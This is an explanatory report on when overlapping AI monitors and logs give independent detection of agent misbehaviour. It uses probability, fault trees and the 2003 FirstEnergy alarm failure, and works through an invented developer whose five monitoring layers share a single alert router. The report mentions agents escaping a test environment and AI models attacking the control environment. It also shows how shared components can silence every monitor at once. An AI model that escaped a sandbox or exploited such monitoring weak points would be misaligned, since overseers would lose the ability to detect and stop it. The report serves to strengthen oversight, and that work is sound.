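# When Overlapping AI Monitors and Logs Count as Independent Detection

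## What a detection layer is and what independence means

AI developers record what their systems do and check those records for signs of trouble. This is most needed for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser and can take many steps without a person watching. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that examines these records and raises alerts. Developers often run several monitors over several sets of records so that one will catch what another misses, but this works only to the extent that the monitors do not miss the same problems.

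In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' escape from a test environment the month before. The company wrote that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, because an attacker then has to get past all of them at once. That benefit depends on the controls being independent, which is harder to check than their number or overlap because those can be read from a diagram of the system.

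Defence in depth is protection by several layers, so that one failure does not defeat the whole. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the trench systems of the First World War. Engineers at Hanford, the wartime plutonium site in Washington state, borrowed the military language for their reactors, whose "lines of defense" ranged from trained operators to a backup for the backup shutdown system. In a 1957 report quoted in NRC (2016), the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that even a destroyed reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed. The phrase "defence in depth" seems to date from 1958. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used it consistently, but slides for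 a June 2016 meeting of the Nuclear Safety Standards Committee (2016) quote a principle that makes the "independent effectiveness" of the levels a necessary part of defence in depth.

AI developers have since adopted the idea. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite both Google DeepMind and OpenAI as appealing to it, and warn that protections that all fail in exactly the same conditions give no more safety than one of them would. They were writing about ways to train safe models, but the point applies equally to monitors.

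### From an event to a response

Suppose an AI agent is working on a coding task inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no permitted route to the internet. The agent needs a file that is not in the sandbox, so it tries to connect to an outside website. Before anyone can stop the agent, a record of the attempt has to pass through six stages.

1. Capture. A sensor writes down that the attempt happened: the time, the program that made it, the address it tried to reach, whether the firewall let it through. If no sensor runs on that machine, or its settings exclude this kind of event, the later stages have nothing to work on.
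2. Transport. Software carries the record from the machine where the event took place to wherever the developer keeps its records. A full queue or an expired credential can delay the record or lose it.
3. Storage. A database holds the record in a form that people and programs can search, for long enough to be useful. It also has to protect the record from alteration, since a record that the agent could delete is worth little.
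4. Analysis. A fixed rule compares the record with what the sandbox permits, or an AI model scores it for suspicion, or an analyst reads it. Most people picture this stage when they hear the word "monitor".
5. Alert. If the analysis finds something, software sends a notification to a recipient and gives it a priority. An alert that lands in an abandoned inbox has failed, however good the analysis behind it.
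6. Response. A person or program with the power to act judges whether the alert is real and does something about it, such as ending the agent's run or cutting off its network access.

A detection layer is the complete route from an event to a person or system that can act on it. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes targets for the last stage of this route: a notification within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity, a page at any hour for the most severe alerts, and a pause of the activity if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when the people it pages do not answer, which makes sense only if an unanswered page counts as a detection failure.

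Because the stages follow one another, small losses add up. If each of the six stages passes on 99% of the relevant events that reach it, about 94% of events (0.99^6) lead to an effective response. The layer's miss rate, the share of relevant events it fails to detect, is therefore about 6%. A developer that tested only the analysis stage, by feeding it stored records and counting what it flagged, would measure a miss rate of 1% and might quote that figure for the whole layer.

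Capture, transport and storage together form the logging layer. A logging layer alone detects nothing, since the database can hold a complete and accurate record of the agent's attempt while the agent carries on. The security field now treats this as a fault in itself. *A09:2021* (2021), an entry in the non-profit OWASP's list of common software security risks, covers failures of monitoring and response as well as failures to keep logs. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025* shows that the 2025 edition calls the category "Logging & Alerting Failures", and a commentary, *The OWASP Top 10*, quotes OWASP's reason: "Great logging with no alerting is of minimal value in identifying security incidents."

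Logs that no monitor examines can still help a developer investigate an incident afterwards. From its logs, OpenAI later established that its agents had written their first known file to an internal software server on 20 April 2026, more than two months before the earliest monitoring alert in its account of the lead-up. Those logs could have helped someone intervene in April only if a monitor had examined them then. A developer that lists such logs among its monitors is therefore counting a means of investigation as a means of detection.

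### A developer with five layers

This report uses an invented developer as its running example. The developer has five detection layers, A to E, and publicly describes them as five independent monitors.

| Layer | What it examines | Where its records come from or go | How its alerts travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's chain of thought | Read from the transcript service | Alert router |
| B | The agent's tool calls | Read from the transcript service | Alert router |
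| C | Activity on the machine (host sensor) | Written to the log store | Alert router |
| D | Network connections (network alarm) | Written to the log store | Alert router |
| E | Use of cloud accounts and credentials (cloud-identity alarm) | Written to the log store | Alert router |

The chain of thought is the written reasoning an AI model produces before it answers or acts. A tool call is an instruction from the model to a tool, for example to run a command. The transcript service saves both as the agent works. The alert router is the software that determines who receives each alert and how. The arrangement is invented, but its parts are not unusual. OpenAI's plan, for example, includes monitors for reasoning and tool actions, sensors on host machines, and monitoring of networks and of identity and access.

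In the earlier example, the agent trying to get its file may write in its chain of thought that it will try an outside website, which layer A can detect. It calls a tool to fetch the page, and the call appears in layer B's input. A program on the machine then opens a connection, which the host sensor in layer C can record, and the connection reaches the edge of the sandbox, which layer D monitors. Layer E probably has nothing to record, because the agent has not used a cloud credential. The developer therefore has at most four layers that can detect this event, even if every layer is working.

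### Redundancy, diversity and common causes

A household has two smoke alarms, one in the hall and one in the kitchen. Neither has a battery, and both run on the same circuit. An electrical fault starts a fire in the wall and trips the circuit breaker, so neither alarm sounds.

The household had redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job, whether or not those ways can fail together. With the power on, the kitchen alarm would have kept working even if the hall sensor had died. But the household had a common-cause failure, meaning that two layers failed from one cause. The circuit was a shared dependency, which is any component, credential, input, model, team or decision that two or more layers need.

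If the household replaces the kitchen alarm with a heat detector on the same circuit, it gains diversity, which means doing the same job by different means. Diversity helps with some causes of failure, since dust that blocks a smoke sensor may not affect a heat sensor. But a tripped breaker would still cut power to both devices, and both would fail unless at least one had a battery.

Nuclear engineers define redundancy more strictly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 glossary defines it as the provision of alternative systems such that any one can do the job regardless of the failure of any other. By that standard, the two alarms on one circuit were never redundant. The looser sense fits AI developers' claims better, because those claims usually establish only that several monitors exist. But a reader who sees "redundant" in a safety document needs to know which sense the writer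 means, because the stricter one already includes much of what an outsider would want the developer to prove.

The IAEA defines common-cause failure in the same way as above and lists many possible causes besides a shared power supply, including design and manufacturing defects, operation or maintenance errors, natural phenomena, human actions, saturated signals and the effects of another failure. Several of these involve no shared equipment. For example, an engineer who misreads a specification can misconfigure two unconnected monitors. Common-cause failures are infrequent in nuclear plants, but they can greatly reduce the availability of safety systems, according to Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*.

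They can also go unnoticed for a long time. The IAEA warns that a backup system's failure may be discovered only during a test or a real emergency. This problem is acute for monitors because one that has stopped receiving records raises no alerts, just like a healthy monitor with nothing to report.

In *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, Strigini (2007) wrote that all the empirical evidence showed diversity gave "some defence" against components failing in the same way. This is encouraging, but much weaker than independence. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) reported a common opinion that identical copies of a defence are useless against a systematic attacker, and that even diverse defences are of doubtful value. They argued for treating the question with probabilities instead. For AI systems, Bloomfield and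 Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend external checks built from conventional software or from AI that differs from the system being monitored, though they concede that some tasks can only be checked with AI. Building diverse monitors may help them fail at different times, but does not guarantee it.

### Two senses of independence

People who call two monitors independent may mean either of two things, and the difference causes a lot of trouble.

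Statistical independence concerns outcomes. Two layers are statistically independent for some kind of event if learning that one of them missed an event does not change the probability that the other missed it. For layers A and D:

P(D misses | A misses) = P(D misses)

The vertical bar means "given that". Because the outcomes are yes-or-no, the equation holds exactly when the misses are uncorrelated, and it must hold for us to multiply the layers' miss rates. Two layers have engineering independence if they share no parts, including data, credentials and staff as well as machinery.

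Engineering independence does not guarantee statistical independence, or the reverse. Suppose two smoke alarms on the same hall ceiling come from different manufacturers, and each has its own battery and sensor. They have engineering independence because they share no parts, but smoke from a fire smouldering behind a closed bedroom door reaches neither. Over many fires, both alarms' misses will be concentrated in closed-door fires, so when one alarm misses a fire, the other is much more likely to miss it too. Their failures are correlated because some fires are harder for both to sense.

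The two alarms on one circuit can also show the reverse case. Suppose a technician tests them 400 times with artificial smoke, always with the power on. Each alarm misses 20 tests, or 5%, for minor reasons of its own, and both miss the same test once, which is what statistical independence predicts for these rates. But this result covers only the tested conditions, which never included a power cut. If the power could never fail, the alarms would remain statistically independent despite sharing a circuit. Similarly, an AI developer that tests its monitors only while the log store and the alert router are running does not learn whether the monitors would fail together if either went down.

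A system diagram and a table of test results are therefore different kinds of evidence. The diagram can show the shared circuit that 400 tests never exercised, but it gives no information about closed doors.

### Independent for which event, and against which causes

The smoke alarms on one circuit were independent with respect to dust but not a tripped breaker. Independence is always relative to a named event and named causes of failure. Layers are independent for that event and those causes if one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. This definition is slightly broader than the equation above because it also includes pairs in which one layer is especially good at catching what the other misses, and such pairs should be included.

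Under this definition, layers A and D are independent against some causes of failure but not others when the agent tries to reach the internet. An outage of the transcript service stops layer A but leaves layer D running, and an outage of the log store can stop layer D but leaves layer A running, so the two layers are independent against either outage alone. They are not independent against a failure of the alert router, which stops alerts from both. The set of layers that could detect an event also depends on the event, even if the developer changes none of the monitors. If the agent uses a cloud credential that it has no permission to use, layer E has something to examine, but layer D may record only ordinary traffic.

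The IAEA's definition of independent equipment is relative in the same way. The equipment must be able to do its job whether or not other equipment works, and it must survive the effects of the event it exists for. The household's alarms failed the second condition as well as the first, because the electrical fault that started the fire also cut their power. An AI agent can cause a similar problem. OpenAI advises developers to assume that models may "attempt to attack the control environment itself". If an agent gains administrator rights on the machine where layer C's sensor runs, the event that layer C is there to detect could also make layer C fail.

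A developer cannot name every cause of failure in advance, and the unforeseen causes are the ones to fear. This is the best argument for diversity. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes diversity as a protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more heavily as the uncertainty or the stakes increase. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, the NRC's reactor safety advisers defended defence in depth on similar grounds, as a way to make up for weaknesses in people's understanding of the risks. But using diverse layers to protect against unknown causes is no evidence that the layers are independent of those causes, and a developer still has to name the causes it knows about.

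The claim "five independent monitors" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out which event the monitors detect and which failures would stop them. The invented developer could instead say that when an agent in a sandbox tries to open an outside connection, layers A and D can each detect the attempt. An outage of either the transcript service or the log store would leave at least one of them working, but a failure of the alert router would stop both. This claim is less impressive, but an outsider can check it, and an auditor would know to start with the router.

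## How correlation changes the joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of relevant events that every layer fails to detect. Suppose the invented developer's layers A and D each miss 10% of an agent's attempts to reach the internet from its sandbox. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of the two rates, 1%, and five such layers would all miss one attempt in 100,000. Without that assumption, the joint miss rate for A and D could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how many attempts both layers miss. The gap between the product and the worst case widens as the developer adds layers. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all fail one time in ten billion if they were independent, and 10% of the time if they always failed together.

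### The joint miss rate of two layers

Let p1 and p2 be the miss rates of two layers. For each relevant event, score a layer 1 if it misses the event and 0 if it detects it. The average of a layer's scores is its miss rate. Now multiply the two layers' scores for each event. The product is 1 only when both layers miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, which gives:

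joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + covariance of the misses

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the same formula for two programs that do the same job. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate only if the covariance is zero. The layers miss the same events more often than multiplication predicts if the covariance is positive, and less often if it is negative.

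An equivalent formula is often easier to think about:

joint miss rate = p1 × P(layer 2 misses | layer 1 misses)

Suppose the developer makes 1,000 harmless test connections from the sandbox. Layer A misses 100 of them, layer D misses 100, and 40 of these are the same connections. The joint miss rate is 4%, four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent, and the covariance is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Layer D misses 10% of all the test connections but 40% of those that layer A misses, and the 40% rate is the relevant one for a developer who wants D as a backup for A.

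The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because the events that both layers miss are a subset of the events that each layer misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, applies the same bound to any number of layers and notes that a stack reaches it when every other layer also misses everything that the layer with the lowest miss rate misses. If layer A missed 10% of events and layer D missed 1%, the pair would miss at most 1%. Adding a layer that does not interfere with the others cannot increase the joint miss rate, but it may not reduce it.

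A given correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each layer misses fewer events. For two layers with the same miss rate p and a correlation r between their misses, the joint miss rate exceeds the multiplied figure, p², by the covariance, r × p × (1 − p). With a correlation of 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% of events jointly miss 1.9%, about twice the multiplied figure of 1%. With the same correlation, two layers that each miss 1% jointly miss about 0.11%, about eleven times the multiplied figure of 0.01%. The correlation accounts for most of the joint misses in the second case, even though 0.1 looks negligible in a table of test results.

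With three or more layers, checking that each pair is independent does not establish that all the layers are independent together. Suppose four kinds of event, W, X, Y and Z, are equally common. Layer 1 misses W and X, layer 2 misses W and Y, and layer 3 misses W and Z. Each layer misses half the events, and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as independence predicts. But all three miss W, so their joint miss rate is 25%, not the 12.5% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. The correct calculation multiplies layer 1's miss rate by the probability that layer 2 misses given that layer 1 missed, and then by the probability that layer 3 misses given that layers 1 and 2 both missed.

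### The beta-factor model

Engineers rarely have enough records of joint failures to estimate all these probabilities, so they often use a simple model with one extra number, beta. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines beta as the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. The model treats the remaining failures as independent. The textbook *Risk Assessment* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508, which includes a checklist for estimating beta, uses this model.

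Suppose each layer misses 10% of events and beta is 20%. A common cause then accounts for 2 percentage points of each layer's miss rate, and the layer's own failures account for the other 8. Two layers both miss an event if the common cause occurs, or if each fails for its own reasons:

joint miss rate = 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264

This is about 2.6%, compared with 1% under independence. The formula ignores the small overlap between the two kinds of failure, but this makes almost no difference here. For n layers, the last term becomes 0.08^n, which soon becomes negligible as n grows.

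| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with beta of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0003% |

Adding copies cannot push the joint miss rate below 2%, because the common cause stops every copy. A new copy may catch only events that the others missed for separate reasons. A developer with two layers therefore does better to work on the common cause than to add a third copy. A third copy would lower the joint miss rate from 2.64% to 2.05%, whereas halving the common part from 2% to 1% would lower it to 1.64% with the original two layers.

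The joint miss rate depends heavily on beta, which can't be read from a diagram. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests a "presumably conservative" beta of 10% for a first pass over a nuclear plant, to find the groups of components that deserve closer study. For two layers that each have a 10% miss rate, even that value gives a joint miss rate of 1.8%, nearly double the 1% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. This beta comes from experience with pumps, valves and similar equipment, so it is not evidence about AI monitors.

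The model also covers only single failures and the failure of the whole group, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains. In the invented developer's system, an outage of the transcript service stops layers A and B but leaves C, D and E running, which a single beta for all five layers cannot represent. The IAEA recommends including every size of joint failure where possible, because leaving out the smaller ones underestimates the frequency of accidents. Its more general model gives a separate probability to the failure of any two particular components, any three, and so on.

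The IAEA procedures also advise analysts to model known dependencies directly and to use parameters such as beta only for causes they have not modelled. The alert router is an obvious candidate for direct modelling. Suppose layers A and D each miss 10% of events, independently, while the router works, but the router is down for 1% of events. Each layer's overall miss rate rises only slightly, from 10% to 10.9%. The joint miss rate almost doubles, from 1% to 1.99%, because every event during an outage gets past both layers. A developer that monitored only the individual miss rates could easily overlook this change.

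### Events that are hard for every layer

The beta-factor model fits a tripped breaker or a failed router well, but it fits the fire behind a closed bedroom door less well because both smoke alarms are working and the fire is hard for them to sense.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics of this for NASA. They studied a technique in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. They showed that the versions' failures will be correlated if some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams never influence one another. Advocates of the technique had hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes.

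Their argument carries over to monitors. Imagine all the layers that a developer's teams might have built for the same job. The difficulty of an event, d, is the share of those layers that would miss it. If the developer picks two layers at random, and separately, the probability that both miss an event of difficulty d is d × d. The joint miss rate is the average of d² over all relevant events. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

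joint miss rate = p² + variance of d

Here p is the average miss rate of a single layer. Because variance cannot be negative, the pair's average joint miss rate is at least p², the rate you get by multiplying the two layers' miss rates. The two rates are equal only if all events, except those with zero probability, are equally hard to detect.

Suppose half the relevant events are easy and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard and each layer misses 40%. Each layer then misses 20.5% of all events. Two layers jointly miss 0.01% of the easy events and 16% of the hard ones, or 8.0% overall. Multiplying 20.5% by itself gives 4.2%, about half the true figure. The difference of 3.8 percentage points is the variance of the miss rate across events.

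This happens because each layer misses 40 hard events for every easy one, so an event that layer 1 misses is almost certainly hard. Layer 2 misses 39% of the events that layer 1 misses, nearly double its normal rate. Neither layer affects the other, and for an event of known difficulty, a miss by one does not change the probability of a miss by the other. The correlation appears only because nobody knows in advance which events will be hard.

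The problem therefore comes from variation in difficulty, not from the average level. If every event had a difficulty of 20.5%, two layers would jointly miss 4.2%, as multiplication predicts. Multiplication is least accurate when almost all events are easy and a few are very hard. In a deliberately artificial example from Littlewood and colleagues, every possible program handles the same 99% of demands correctly. The average program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails on 0.37%, more than 100 times the 0.0034% that multiplication gives. Monitoring may well resemble this example, since a monitor that catches nearly all clumsy misbehaviour can have a very low miss rate and still often miss the few events that matter most.

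Extra layers help more here than they do against a common cause, but less than they would if misses were independent. In the example with easy and hard events, three layers jointly miss 3.2% of events and five miss 0.5%, whereas multiplying the layers' individual miss rates would give 0.9% and 0.04%. Each new layer catches 60% of the hard events that remain, so the joint miss rate has no fixed minimum above zero. It would have one if some events had a difficulty of 100%. For instance, if all the monitors rely on sensors that don't record a certain kind of event, they will all miss it, and the joint miss rate can't fall below that kind's share of all events.

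Eckhardt and Lee also estimated how much correlated failures weaken systems that take a majority vote. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable to them, with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000. Using five versions reduced the failure probability by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would have taken 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough under independence.

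In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published in 1986, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Diversity still helped on average, since systems that took the majority answer of three versions were about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some were less reliable than some single versions.

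These averages may not hold for a particular pair of monitors. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions might fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. An event's difficulty is also nearly impossible to measure directly, because that would require many separately built layers. Their model gives a developer with no other information a reason to expect positive correlation, but the developer still needs joint test results to calculate the joint miss rate of its own layers.

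### Methods with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both layers came from the same process, so that the same events were hard for both. A developer can instead choose deliberately different methods, such as a language model that reads tool calls and a fixed rule that checks network destinations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each event now has two difficulties, dA for the first method and dB for the second, and the joint miss rate becomes:

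joint miss rate = pA × pB + covariance of dA and dB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the first method misses 1% of one half of the events and 40% of the other half, as before, but the second method's rates are reversed. Each still misses 20.5% overall. But in both halves, one method misses 1% and the other misses 40%, so the joint miss rate is 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. This is about a tenth of what multiplying the overall rates predicts, and a twentieth of the joint miss rate when both methods are weak on the same half.

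An experiment on railway signalling software suggests that this can happen outside a made-up example. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed the results of 27 computer science students who looked for planted faults in two programs by reading the code, and 36 who did so by testing how the programs behaved. In the second program, the average fault escaped 44% of the readers and 49% of the testers. Multiplying these rates predicts that one reader and one tester would both miss 21.7% of the faults, but calculating the joint rate fault by fault gave 17.9%. One fault escaped 94% of testers but only 15% of readers, and another escaped 81% of readers but only 28% of testers.

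In the first program there was no such benefit, as the fault-by-fault calculation gave 19.9%, slightly worse than the multiplied figure of 19.4%. Combining the two methods was still better than using either one twice, since two code readers would have missed 23.5% of the faults and two testers 28.2%. Pairing different methods can therefore help even when their misses are positively correlated. The evidence is limited, because the students were looking for only 16 faults in total. The researchers also didn't observe pairs at work, but calculated the joint figures by assuming that a reader and a tester miss any given fault independently.

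A developer who sorts events into a few classes, multiplies the miss rates within each class and averages the results can still underestimate the joint miss rate, because this method treats all events in a class as equally hard to detect. Littlewood and colleagues tried it on the same data, sorting the 16 faults into two classes. For one code reader and one tester, the estimate was 18.8%, close to the 18.9% from the full data. For two code readers, it was 20.7%, compared with 24.4% from the full data, because faults within a class still varied in difficulty.

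A second layer has to be good at detecting what the first one misses, not just different from it. Suppose half of all events are hard, and a developer has a layer that misses 1% of easy events and 40% of hard ones. The developer adds a new kind of monitor that misses 60% of easy events and 45% of hard ones. Because the new monitor misses more of the easy events than the hard ones, multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates overstates their joint miss rate. The actual joint rate is 9.3%, but two separately built layers of the first kind would miss only 8.0%, because the new monitor misses more hard events than a second layer of the first kind would.

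A developer also can't assume that different methods will have different hard cases. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and they also doubted independence in systems whose parts use different inputs and work on different principles. Measurements of AI monitors are starting to appear. Yang found that a set of fixed rules and an AI model missed dangerous actions together about as often as multiplying their miss rates would predict, while two AI models did so several times as often.

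### False alarms and the cost of agreement

The joint miss rates above assume that an alert from any one layer triggers a response. This rule catches the most events, but it also passes on every layer's false alarms. As Yang explains, a stack misses an event only if all its layers miss it, whereas any single layer can cause a false alarm.

Let f be the share of harmless events on which a layer raises an alert. The probability that one layer stays quiet on a harmless event is 1 − f. If false alarms are independent, the probability that all n layers stay quiet is (1 − f)^n, so the probability of at least one false alarm is:

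1 − (1 − f)^n

If five layers each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless runs, independently of one another, then at least one layer will raise a false alarm on 4.9% of them. For a developer whose agents complete 10,000 harmless runs a day, staff would have to deal with about 490 falsely flagged runs, compared with 100 if there were only one layer. If one harmful run is also flagged that day, staff would have to pick it out from those 490.

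Correlation between false alarms, by contrast, reduces the number of runs staff must examine. If all five layers raised false alarms on exactly the same runs, staff would have only 100 to examine. Ideally, the layers would raise false alarms on the same runs but miss different ones, though a developer usually cannot change one correlation without affecting the other.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring two layers to agree before anyone responds. A false alarm then requires both layers to be wrong about the same harmless event, which happens with probability f² if their false alarms are independent. But the pair now misses an event if either layer misses it, so the miss rate becomes p1 + p2 minus the joint miss rate. The table compares several rules for layers that each miss 10% of relevant events and raise false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. It assumes independent false alarms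 throughout, and its last column uses the beta-factor model for misses.

| Rule for responding | False alarms | Misses if independent | Misses with beta of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two layers | 1.99% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Both of two layers | 0.01% | 19% | 17.4% |
| Any of three layers | 2.97% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Any two of three layers | 0.03% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

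Requiring both of two layers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses almost twice as many events as one layer alone. Requiring two of three layers to agree is a better compromise, though how much this raises the miss rate depends on the correlation between misses. If misses are independent, requiring two of three layers to flag an event instead of any one of them multiplies the miss rate by 28. With a beta of 20%, the miss rate less than doubles, because most of the remaining misses come from the common cause and would occur under either rule. A developer that wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate how much requiring agreement raises the miss rate.

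Agreement rules do badly on events that most layers miss. If an event has a difficulty of 60%, a single layer misses it 60% of the time, and three separately built layers all miss it 21.6% of the time. A rule that requires two of the three to agree misses it 64.8% of the time, and a majority rule with more layers misses it even more often. Eckhardt and Lee found that such events can make a larger voting system less reliable than a smaller one.

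Diversity can also make detection worse when a rule requires layers to agree. Suppose three kinds of event each make up 10% of the total, and each of three layers misses two of the kinds, with a different pair for each layer. Every layer then misses 20% of events. Exactly one layer detects each kind, so the joint miss rate is zero, but a rule that requires two layers to agree misses all three kinds, or 30% of events. Three identical copies of one layer would have missed only 20%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple recipe for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three system. A developer that requires agreement between layers therefore has to test them under that rule, because the system can fail to respond even when the joint miss rate is low.

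## How shared infrastructure silences several monitors at once

The alert router in the earlier example was down for only 1% of events, but this almost doubled the joint miss rate of two layers. A developer's engineers can find components like this before an outage by listing what each layer needs and marking whatever appears on more than one list. They can then work out which combinations of failures would stop every layer.

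### Tracing what each layer needs

An engineer starts with one event and one layer, follows the record through the six stages from capture to response, and lists everything that must work for it to reach the next stage. Keys, clocks and update systems are easier to forget than sensors and databases because people rarely think about them until they fail.

| What the layer needs | How its failure can stop the layer |
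|---|---|
| Capture software | The sensor crashes, or nobody installed it on a new machine |
| Credentials | A key expires and the database rejects new records |
| Network | Records or alerts cannot reach the next stage |
| Queue | Records arrive faster than the queue can pass them on, and it drops some |
| Storage | The database fills up or goes down |
| Clock | A record carries the wrong time, so a rule that checks the last ten minutes skips it |
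| Configuration | A setting excludes this kind of event |
| Deployment system | A faulty update reaches many machines at once |
| Alert router | The alert goes to the wrong person, or to nobody |

The engineer then does the same for the other layers and marks every item that appears on more than one list. The entries have to be specific, since "a database" on two lists could mean one database or two. Tracing each item down a level or two also helps, because two services with different names and owners may still depend on the same key, administrator account or data centre.

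For the invented developer, the transcript service is on the lists for layers A and B, the log store is on the lists for C, D and E, and the alert router is on all five lists. For now, we assume that no other component is on more than one list.

### From a fault tree to cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram of the events that could lead to an unwanted outcome, according to PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*. The NRC's *Fault tree handbook* (1981) describes the method as deductive, meaning that the analyst starts with the outcome and works back to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) called the NRC handbook the leading technical source on the subject.

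The tree has to start from a specific event. Here, an agent uses a cloud credential without permission and sends a file to an outside server, which gives all five layers something to examine. The top of the tree is the outcome that no layer's alert reaches anyone. This happens only if every layer fails, so the top is an "and" with five branches. Each branch is an "or", because a layer fails if any one thing it needs fails. Layer A, for example, fails if the router is down, the transcript service is down, or the monitor reads the chain of thought and does not flag anything.

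Let R, T and L stand for failures of the router, the transcript service and the log store, and a to e for each layer's own misses. The tree then reads:

no alert = (R or T or a) and (R or T or b) and (R or L or c) and (R or L or d) and (R or L or e)

R appears in every bracket, so it is enough by itself. T appears in both of the brackets for layers A and B, and L in all three of the others. The expression therefore simplifies to:

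no alert = R or [(T or (a and b)) and (L or (c and d and e))]

Multiplying out the square brackets gives four combinations of failures, and R alone is the fifth. These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that silence every layer. If the router and the log store both failed, every layer would also be silenced, but that combination is not minimal because the router's failure is enough by itself.

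In this hypothetical example, the router is down for 0.5% of events, the transcript service for 2% and the log store for 1%. Each layer also misses 10% of events for reasons specific to that layer, and all these failures are independent.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Alert router | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Transcript service and log store | 2% × 1% | 0.02% |
| Log store, with misses by A and B | 1% × 10% × 10% | 0.01% |
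| Transcript service, with misses by C, D and E | 2% × 10% × 10% × 10% | 0.002% |
| Misses by all five layers | 10% multiplied five times | 0.001% |

The first two rows consist entirely of infrastructure failures and add up to 0.52%. A developer that multiplied the five layers' miss rates would claim a joint miss rate of 0.001%, about one five-hundredth of that. With all five rows, the joint miss rate is about 0.53%. (Adding the rows slightly overcounts events in which two cut sets occur together, but this makes almost no difference at these sizes.)

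The table also shows where to spend money. A sixth monitor that used the same log store and alert router would reduce the joint miss rate from 0.533% to 0.530%. A second router that failed independently of the first would reduce it to about 0.035%. An outsider who doesn't have the probabilities can still ask for the cut sets that contain a single item, because each of those items can defeat all the layers by itself.

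The calculation assumes that the three shared components fail independently. If the transcript service and the log store ran in the same building, the second row of the table would be much too low. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a power interruption on 7 February 2026 at one data centre in the western United States, which disrupted many of the company's cloud services. Microsoft listed Application Insights, a product that customers use to monitor their software, among the affected services, and delayed monitoring data was one of the lingering symptoms. If a similar fault took down both the transcript service and the log store for 0.1% of events, the probability of the second cut set would rise from 0.02% to about 0.12%.

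### FirstEnergy's alarm software, August 2003

A second router also helps only if the fault that stops the first does not spread to the second. FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had a backup for its alarm system on 14 August 2003 and still lost its alarms. Its control room used an energy management system that collected readings from the grid and alerted operators to important changes. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. It produced no more alarms, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its input buffer.

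At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and the system automatically moved its programs, including the stalled alarm software, to a standby server. The standby failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy had a backup server but no separate backup for the alarm software, so the transfer carried the fault to the standby.

Each server failure automatically paged the company's computer support staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. The start-up checks showed all the expected processes running, but the alarm software was still frozen. The support staff did not test the alarms or tell the operators about the server failures. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, found in its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, that FirstEnergy had no system for detecting an alarm failure and no periodic check of the alarm software. More than 90 minutes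 passed before the operators began to suspect a fault. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Most of the energy management system was still collecting valid readings. NERC concluded that if the operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have found the first of these outages on their displays soon after it happened.

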